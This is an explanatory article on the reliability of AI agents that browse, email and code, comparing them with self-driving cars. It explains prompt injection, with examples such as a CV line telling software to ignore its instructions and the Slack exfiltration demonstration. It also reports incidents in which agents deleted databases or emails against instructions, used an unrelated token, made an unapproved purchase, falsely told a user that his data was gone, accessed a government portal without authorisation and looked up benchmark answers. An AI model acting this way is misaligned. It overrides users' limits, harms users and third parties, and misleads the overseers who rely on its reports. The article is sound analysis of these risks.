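# How reliable are AI agents that browse the web, send email and commit code? The comparison with self-driving cars and the threat from hostile content

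## What do these agents do, and why compare them with self-driving cars?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write answers. The model itself only produces text, by predicting how a given text continues, one small piece (a token) at a time. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a mail program or a command line. *AI in 2026*, Shivam's review of the year for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, illustrates the difference between a chatbot and an agent with the example of booking a flight. A chatbot could tell a traveller how to book one, while an agent could search for flights, compare them, fill in the passenger's details and complete the booking once the traveller approves.

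Some products now combine browsing, email and code. OpenAI introduced an always-on agent called Dots in September 2026 and later opened it to subscribers of its $20-a-month plan. A Dot works on its own virtual computer, uses data from services such as Gmail and Slack, and can take passwords from a password manager to sign in to websites for its user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI gives ChatGPT Plus subscribers access to Dots agent*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that a Dot can also start jobs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses.

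An agent's mistake can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer, because the agent could send its user's tax documents to a stranger or commit faulty code that a company then runs.

### One task, step by step

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how Codex works and calls the agent loop the heart of every AI agent. An invented task shows how the loop runs. A developer who looks after a small hotel's website types, "Find Maria's email about the booking form, fix the bug she describes and tell her when it's done."

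1. The agent's software assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will receive. It contains standing instructions from the agent's maker, a list of the tools the model may ask for, a few facts about the computer, and the developer's request.
2. The model responds to the prompt. Its response is either a final message to the user or a tool call, meaning a request that the software then carries out. Here it is a tool call: search the mailbox for messages from Maria.
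3. The software runs the search, appends Maria's email to the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, prompt back to the model. Maria writes that the form rejects every date after the 12th of the month.
4. The model asks for the form's source file from the code repository, the store in which a team keeps its code and the history of changes to it. The file turns out to use a calendar component that somebody else wrote. So the model asks for the component's public documentation page, which explains that the latest version expects the month before the day.
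5. The model requests an edit to the file, then a run of the tests, then a commit, which records the change in the repository.
6. The model requests an email to Maria, and the mail program reports that it has sent one.
7. The model now produces a message instead of another tool call: the form works and Maria knows. That ends the turn, and control returns to the developer.

Real tasks can run much longer. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Every result goes onto the end of the prompt, so the prompt can outgrow the context window, the maximum length a model can handle at once. Codex then replaces the accumulated items with a shorter list that represents them.

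The growing prompt is also the model's only record of the task, including what the developer wanted or what Maria complained about. A misreading at step 3 therefore stays in the prompt and can affect each later request, as can a sentence that somebody planted there.

The closing message is only the model's account of what happened. By the time the developer reads it, the edit has been made and the email sent, unless the designers have made the agent stop for approval first. OpenAI's agents often ask for confirmation before certain consequential steps, such as sending an email or completing a purchase, according to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025).

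### One stream of text, and the user's own logins

By the end of the hotel task, the prompt contains text from at least four sources: the agent's maker, the developer, Maria, and whoever wrote the documentation page. Only the maker and the developer should give the agent orders, but the model receives all the text as one sequence of tokens.

The software does label what it sends to the model. In Codex, each item of the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it, and tool results have their own type. These labels guide the model, but nothing forces it to follow them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions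 and data inside a prompt, because they only predict the next token.

David C contrasts this with an older problem with databases. Programs query many databases in a language called SQL, and for nearly 30 years attackers have typed fragments of SQL into web forms in the hope that the database would run them. Programmers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which ensures that the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to rank its instructions above anything in the data that resembles one, or mark which passages are data, but in his view the underlying technology still does not distinguish between the two. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever solve the problem as completely as programmers solved it for SQL. That is a judgement about how present models work, and no one has proved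 it, but it explains why he advises designers to plan for a model that someone can fool.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text or images in material that an agent will read, so that the model treats them as instructions. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The applicant can try this without access to the recruiter's system, because the system will process the CV he submits.

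The harm such an attack can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do, and agents typically act with their user's access. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that in the agent mode of the company's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, the agent views pages, clicks and types "just as you would". The agent can also use a webmail account the user is logged in to, unless the user chooses to start it logged out. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes how businesses can connect ChatGPT to Outlook, Google Drive and the code-hosting service GitHub. These connections use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application defined access to an account without sharing the password.

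In the hotel example, the mail server and the repository accept the agent's requests because they carry the developer's credentials. Neither checks whether she wanted this particular email or change. Security engineers call a program in this position a deputy, and a "confused deputy" is one that someone with fewer privileges has tricked into using its privileges on their behalf. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and suggests estimating the danger by considering the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

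Restrictions on one of an agent's tools may not apply to its others. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can reach. Bolin points out that tools from other suppliers run outside this sandbox and must enforce their own limits.

### The comparison of January 2025

The comparison with cars comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 paper by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI. The paper tests whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, resist attacks better when they use more computation. It found that in many cases they do, with important exceptions. The comparison appears in the introduction, as part of the case for why resistance to attacks matters.

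That introduction begins with the long failure to protect image classifiers from attack. They have outperformed people on a standard test for nearly a decade, yet attackers can still fool them with changes too small to see. The researchers quote Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in such attacks, summing up the field: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". They then write that getting agents to browse, send email and add code to a repository reliably "can be seen as analogous" to getting self-driving cars to drive without accidents. An agent that forwards the wrong email or creates a security vulnerability may well cause far-reaching real-world harm. Agents also face adversaries, "rarely present in the self-driving case", who could control some of the web pages, files and images that the agents take in.

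This passage makes two claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that an agent's errors matter in the way that crashes matter. An email cannot be unsent, and a flaw in published code can be running on many machines before anyone notices it. If this is right, "usually works" is too low a standard for an agent, as it would be for a car. Zaremba and colleagues word the claim cautiously ("can be seen as", "may well") and give no accident or failure rate to support it. They also don't suggest that agents' errors are as deadly as crashes. Many are easy to undo; the hotel's developer can reverse a bad commit in a minute if she notices it.

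The researchers do offer an example for their other claim, which is about adversaries. In 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could extract confidential data from private channels of the workplace chat service Slack. The attacker put malicious instructions in a message in a public channel, and Slack's AI assistant followed them. The demonstration shows that this attack was possible in a commercial product, but not how often criminals carry out such attacks. The researchers acknowledge that adversaries limit their comparison with self-driving cars, because a car maker can mostly assume that nobody has designed the road to cause a crash.

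The software developer Simon Willison highlighted the passage on the day OpenAI announced the paper, in a blog post also titled *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Willison, 2025). He thought the researchers clearly understood why the problem was so serious, but he also pointed out what they had left unsolved. They list conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack, and say their work does not address the first, which is the ability to separate its context into components and so tell data from instructions. Willison calls the mixing of the two in one stream the "original sin" of language models. The day after it announced the paper, OpenAI released Operator, a product that controls a web browser for its user. The company was calling it its first "agent" (Willison, 2025).

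Ten months later, in its guidance of November 2025, OpenAI instead described prompt injection as a form of social engineering, similar to phishing emails that trick people into giving away sensitive information. Its goal is an agent as trustworthy as a security-minded colleague. The guidance mentions self-driving cars once, when it advises users to watch an agent working on a bank's website and likens this to keeping their hands on the wheel. Such a car still needs an attentive driver, whereas the January paper mentioned only cars that drive without accidents.

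### Reliability, adversarial robustness and severity

It helps to separate reliability from adversarial robustness, although Zaremba and colleagues use the word "reliably" to introduce a discussion of attackers. Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent does what its user asked, and how bad its failures are, when nobody is attacking it. Adversarial robustness is how well it keeps to its task when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail.

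Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw the line in the same place. The Princeton group measures reliability under "natural variation and incidental faults", for example when a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or when a tool fails to answer in time, and it leaves attacks out. (The group calls an agent's steadiness under such everyday disturbances "robustness", which is easy to confuse with the adversarial kind.)

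Suppose the hotel's developer runs her task ten times, and in one run the agent emails a different Maria. This is a failure of reliability, since nobody intended it. Now suppose the documentation page contains a hidden line telling AI agents to forward the latest booking confirmations to an outside address, and the agent does so. This is a failure of adversarial robustness. Either failure may send guest data to the wrong inbox, and the developer might not be able to tell from the sent-mail folder alone which one occurred.

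Two formulas that Zaremba and colleagues give for training a model make the difference exact. Let x be an input, y the correct response, f the model, and L a loss, a number that grows as the response gets worse. Ordinary training tries to minimise

E[ L(f(x), y) ],

the average loss over inputs drawn from some typical distribution. Training against an adversary tries to minimise

E[ max L(f(t(x)), y) ],

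where the maximum runs over every alteration t in a set T that leaves the correct response unchanged. The first formula averages over what typically turns up. The second assumes that, for each input, someone has picked the most damaging alteration available.

So an excellent average can hide a serious weakness. If an agent goes wrong on one web page in 10,000, a user whose agent opens 50 pages a day will meet such a page about once in 200 days. But an attacker who works out what on that page causes the error can put it in front of the agent every time. More testing on ordinary pages would make the 1 in 10,000 estimate more precise, but would do little to help predict how often an attacker would succeed. Testing against attackers is difficult too. Nobody can write down T in advance, since attackers find attacks that developers didn't know to train against.

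Severity, the amount of harm a failure does, is a separate quantity whether or not there is an attacker. If the email to the wrong Maria says "the form works again", it costs an apology. If it has the hotel's guest list attached, it may be a data breach. Rabanser and colleagues put frequency and severity together in a safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

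A violation here means breaking a set constraint, such as a ban on exposing personal data, and low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks and one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% both score 0.99, though few people would consider them equivalent. For a related reason, the researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. Otherwise, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

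## What damage have agents done by mistake?

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. No attacker was involved. Accidents like this usually become public through one unhappy user's posts, but in this case both the founder of PocketOS and the company that hosted the database published accounts. The two accounts agree on most of the facts.

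### The PocketOS deletion

The founder, Jer Crane, posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. He says PocketOS was using the programming tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail did not match what the system expected.

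The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's servers deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume held both the production database, which customers were using, and its backups.

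The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing some recent customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

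By 27 April, Railway's chief executive had told Crane that the data had been recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that the customer has all its data again. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and the agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. He doesn't say which copy Railway used to restore the data.

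Some widely read accounts were written before the data was recovered. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, treats the three months of data as permanently lost, which was a fair reading of Crane's first post. The evidence of the recovery came later, from Railway and from Crane himself, who had no obvious reason to play down his loss. No outsider seems to have checked that every record was restored.

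### How much of the blame belongs to the infrastructure?

Crane argues that the agent's error was only part of the failure, and he blames Railway more than the model. Railway's interface let a single request delete a volume, with no second step. The token he had created for a minor job allowed any action, and Railway had not warned him of this when he created it. He does not consider copies stored in the same volume as the original to be backups. Railway was also encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its platform, and had promoted its service for doing so the day before the accident.

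Crane also blames Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands. PocketOS had added its own safety rules to the project, but such rules only guide the model. Crane therefore concludes that the token system and the interface that receives the request have to enforce the limits. The accident supports his conclusion, because the same request would have produced an error message if the token had covered only web domains.

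Railway concedes much of this. Abdelwahab writes that a person who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, while the same deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to both. The two sides still disagree about the tokens. Crane says every Railway token gives unrestricted access. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one project, but admits that the steps for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious.

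Both men had interests to protect. Crane had angry customers and had contacted lawyers. His company had also left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, though he says he would never have kept it there if he had known what it could do. Abdelwahab was defending a hosting business that wants customers who use agents. But his article and Crane's post describe the same chain of events, in which a narrower token, a delay or a confirmation step could each have saved the database. The agent still erred by sending a destructive request that nobody wanted. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

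Crane also relies on the agent's "confession" as evidence. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. That may be what went wrong. But the model wrote this after the deletion, in reply to a question that assumed a fault, so it is weak evidence of why the agent sent the deletion request. In an earlier case, an agent's account of its own accident was far from the truth.

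### The Replit database, an inbox and 48,000 files

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. During a "code and action freeze", when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted the application's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore them, but on 19 July he reported that the restore function had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

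Most of the story comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this should never be possible. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and Masad offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). The false statement about recovery could have done more lasting damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and given up. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. He also tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, which he said the agent broke within seconds.

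The best-documented email case happened in February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was testing the open-source agent OpenClaw on her own mail. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox.

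Yue believes that the agent lost her instruction to wait because her real inbox was much larger than the test one. The agent filled its context window, and the software then shortened the accumulated text, much as Codex does. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* calls this step context compaction. Yue wasn't certain that this was the whole cause. She had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one.

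The amount of mail she lost is also uncertain. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

In September 2026 a developer reported a larger loss, though the evidence for it is much thinner. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make eleven repairs to software that analyses historical prices of stock options. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went well. The eleventh required the agent to clear out an old test environment containing 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to other places on the disk. These junctions pointed to the developer's working files.

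According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent had written its own cleanup script, which guarded against following symbolic links but not junctions, a similar kind of pointer. The script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the test environment, and the rest were live files. The script also destroyed the local project history kept by the version-control program Git. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents.

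The agent promptly told the developer that it had broken something. The only source for the account is one Reddit post, which has since disappeared from the site. TechRadar's first report, *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, says only that the deletion "allegedly" happened. Reddit commenters mostly blamed the developer for not keeping a copy on a remote server. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* found no firm information about how many files he recovered.

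### An unwanted purchase and a government website

OpenAI's browsing agent Operator caused a far smaller loss a few weeks after its release in January 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, had logged it in to grocery services that held his credit cards, and he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He writes in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) that he walked away from his computer and then got an alert from his card company. Operator had bought a dozen eggs on the delivery service Instacart for $31.43.

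The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, service, priority and bag charges and a tip made up the rest. Operator reported the total as $19.68. OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that it had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

In another of Fowler's tests, Operator told him about an internet plan for $13 a month. The page offered a plan $13 cheaper than his current one, but Operator had missed the minus sign. The error did no harm because Fowler looked at the page before agreeing to anything.

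The most serious case so far affecting an outsider came in June 2026, when an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data while researching medical spending. OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend. The company found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or deleted anything, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is a poor guide to what a customer's agent would do.

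OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. It wrote to a public email address, and agency staff noticed the message the next day. Documents the government released in November show that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, and that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

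The government set up a task force and began reviewing its computer systems. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI told Australians it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents.

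### Kinds of loss, and who bears them

| Case | What was lost | Can anyone undo it? | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Data; service to rental firms | Data restored; the disrupted weekend cannot be | PocketOS, its customers and people collecting cars |
| Replit, July 2025 | Data | Yes, by restoring an earlier version | The user |
| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Data (emails) | Unclear | The user |
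| Deleted files, September 2026 | Data, including the project's history | Unclear | The user |
| Operator, February 2025 | Money ($31.43) | A refund could reverse it | The user |
| Medicare, June 2026 | Privacy of non-public government data | No; nobody can reverse the access | The Australian government, a third party |

Most of the accidents on the list are deletions. The two deletions that sounded worst at first, at PocketOS and Replit, were the only two whose victims are known to have recovered their data. The number of records an agent deletes is therefore a poor measure of the harm, which depends on whether a usable copy survives somewhere the agent's request cannot reach. The user may not know at the time whether such a copy exists. Crane thought he had lost three months of bookings, and the agent told Lemkin that his data was gone.

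Other victims can't count on the same rescue, even from Railway. In *Database Recovery*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer called persone950 asked for help with a production database lost by mistake. Railway replied automatically that it does not recover data lost through a user's own actions. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had lost the contents of a database to a command run inside it. According to the pinned answer, this was very different from the PocketOS case, where the agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway's interface. An agent that can run commands could cause either kind of loss.

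Backups don't help with every kind of harm. Railway could restore the rental firms' bookings, but the firms had already spent a Saturday without the records they needed. A loss of privacy is even harder to undo. Once an agent has read a confidential file, its operator can delete the copies and promise not to use them, but the file's owner has to trust the operator. In the Medicare case, as far as OpenAI could establish, the files held statistics and program settings. The same access to patient records would have been much more serious, and just as irreversible.

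Most of these losses fell on people who had chosen to use an agent and could have limited its access. But the motorists waiting for their cars had probably never heard of PocketOS, and Services Australia had no part in OpenAI's tests. A user can weigh the hours an agent saves against the risk of losing a folder, while third parties bear the risk without saving any time and have no say in what the agent is allowed to access.

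### What a list of accidents leaves out

Six cases show that such failures happen and give some idea of how. They don't show how often, because news reports don't count the tasks in which agents did no damage. The rate also depends on how many failures go unreported. As a hypothetical example, suppose the public hears of ten serious deletions in a year in which agents complete ten million tasks. The rate is one in a million if those were the only ten, but one in 10,000 if victims publicise only one deletion in a hundred.

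OpenAI's own search does not give a reliable rate either. The company says it has reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. But one organisation may have suffered several incidents, the search was still going on in October, and training runs differ from customers' tasks. The search is also for a particular kind of misconduct, so it would not necessarily count mistakes such as an unwanted purchase of eggs.

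Mistakes are more likely to be reported when the victim has an audience or the story is dramatic. Lemkin and Crane had audiences on X, Fowler had a newspaper column, and an alignment director losing control of her own inbox appeals to the press. Each new story also draws attention to others like it. Within days of Lemkin's posts, the software engineer Vanlightly came across a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted a man's files. A developer whose agent commits a subtly wrong calculation has a less dramatic story to post, and may never discover the error. Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that Australia might not have discovered even the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

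Public collections of incidents introduce further errors, some of which overstate the harm. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss". The entry is machine-written and dates from the day Crane learned that his data was safe. Anyone who adds up such entries by severity would count three months of bookings as lost, even though Railway returned them.

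## How often do agents fail when nobody attacks them?

Researchers cannot calculate a failure rate from accident reports, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to check each result. The main figure is usually accuracy, the share of attempts in which an agent succeeds, but two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with.

### Two agents with the same average

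Suppose a hotel tests two agents on the same ten office jobs, and each succeeds 90% of the time. Agent A has a 90% chance of success each time it attempts any of the jobs. Agent B always fails to refund guests who paid in a foreign currency, but always completes the other nine jobs.

The measure pass^k can distinguish the two agents. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Agent A's pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Agent B's is 0.90, because nine of its ten jobs succeed every time the hotel repeats them.

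Another is outcome consistency. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²,

which is 1 when the result is always the same and 0 when successes and failures are equally common. Agent B scores 1 even on the refunds, since it fails them every time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
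| At least one success in eight attempts | Almost 1 | 0.90 |

The hotel can learn that Agent B consistently fails at foreign refunds and give those to a person. Agent A could fail on any task, so someone has to check all its work. But if checking is quick and failures do no harm, A may be the better choice, because a second attempt will usually succeed where the first failed. Rabanser and colleagues similarly say that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

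### How errors add up over many steps

An agent has more chances to go wrong on a long task. If a task takes 100 steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, the chance that it makes no errors is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Codex can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so 100 steps is realistic.

This calculation assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Treating 0.37 as the success rate also assumes that any single error ruins the task, which is often untrue. A coding agent, for example, may see a test fail and fix the mistake. If it repairs nine out of ten of its errors, the chance of finishing without an unrepaired one rises to 0.999^100, or about 0.90.

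Errors can also cluster, since one misreading can lead to several wrong steps. For the same average number of errors, clustering leaves more runs with no errors, but the runs that go wrong may include five unwanted actions instead of one.

### The same desktop task, ten times over

Real agents fall between A and B. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. It succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about 42% of the tasks.

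The researchers also compared several models, running each three times per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70% of its runs, and its pass^3 was 61%. If it had a 0.70 chance of success on every task, like Agent A, its pass^3 would have been only about 35%. Its failures were therefore concentrated, though not completely, on particular tasks, as B's are.

Chance is an obvious possible cause, because a model normally picks each token partly at random. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three smaller models. Two became more reliable and one became less reliable, but all three still failed on tasks they had solved before. Small changes to the computer's appearance that were irrelevant to the task lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61% to 56%.

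Ambiguous instructions mattered more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. They also tried a simulated user who explained what was wrong after a failed attempt and let the agent try again, up to five times. With this feedback, Kimi 2.5's pass^3 rose from 36% to 63%.

A real user would probably see smaller gains, because the rewritten instructions drew on the program that marked the tasks, and the simulated user also had access to information about the marking. The hotel's developer doesn't know in advance which detail her agent will misread. Still, the results suggest that some apparent unreliability comes from ambiguous requests, and that an agent could avoid some failures by asking for clarification.

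### The Princeton measurements

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton count repeated success as only part of reliability. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics to measure them.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics compare or count |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcomes; kinds of action; order of actions; cost and time |
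| Robustness | Does it cope with everyday disturbances? | Accuracy with faulty tools; with changed data formats; with reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations |

Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under the disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims to be 80% sure. Discrimination is the probability that a task it completed received a higher confidence rating than a task it failed. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and is "70% sure" of every one has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check.

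The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 questions that can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds in a database. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

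Every agent attempted each task five times. The researchers then gave it five reworded versions of each request, with abbreviations and occasional typos like those in real users' messages. In further tests, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, for example by timing out, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the records for violations.

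Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Outcome consistency across the 15 agents ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but perform them in a different order.

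Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Rewording the request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that interprets the request slightly differently can run a different web search. This weakness matters because people instruct agents in their own words.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. So an agent's confidence may now match its overall success rate more closely but still not show which of its answers are wrong.

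Recent models also broke fewer rules. The worst agent avoided violations in 67% of tasks and the best in 99%. On τ-bench the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. High-severity violations were rare, but an airline that handles a million requests would still have some.

### How far to trust these scores

The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and with only 26 airline tasks, one task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues tried only one set of agent software on each benchmark, and other software might produce different results. Their safety figures depend on a language model's judgement. Where they could, they turned off the random choice of tokens, which may make agents look more reliable than in normal use. The tests do not cover models released after May 2026.

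The consistency scores can also mislead. The agent with the lowest accuracy, about 17%, had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen, largely because it kept failing the same tasks. Using only five runs per task also raises scores slightly. An agent with a true 0.5 chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because five runs can't split evenly. The formula in the first public version of the paper made scores too low, because it gave zero to any task where the five results were not unanimous. Princeton University has since corrected it.

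The group also found that agents could get the GAIA answers during the test. The answers were in a file the agents had access to, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted copies. The researchers blocked access to both for the final version. An agent that looks up answers may be accurate and consistent on the benchmark but fail at a customer's task that has no published answer.

### Will better models solve the problem anyway?

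One objection is that reliability does not need to be measured separately, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and if it always says it is certain, it is also perfectly calibrated.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds for a perfect agent but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect models to remain imperfect because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Until models are perfect, two with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as Agents A and B do. A model can also do well on a benchmark's own wording but much worse when a user phrases the request differently.

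The reply is convincing for agents with an accuracy of 80%, about the highest in the study, but less convincing as a prediction. Harder benchmarks will keep average scores down, yet an agent could still come close to perfection at one routine job, and a hotel that wants it only for that job doesn't need it to answer the hardest questions researchers can think of.

The published scores also partly support the objection. The four most accurate agents had the four highest scores for outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. Capability seems to help, but even an agent that scores 0.87 gets different results from one run to the next on many tasks. To find out whether better models will close the gap on a particular job, the hotel would have to test them on that job.

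### Success on longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studies how agents' success rates change with task length. It times people with the relevant skills on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate.

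A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to a fifth, and the 50% figure for Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours. A model described as able to do a day's work may therefore be the same one described as trustworthy for an hour's work. Even at the 80% horizon, it fails one time in five.

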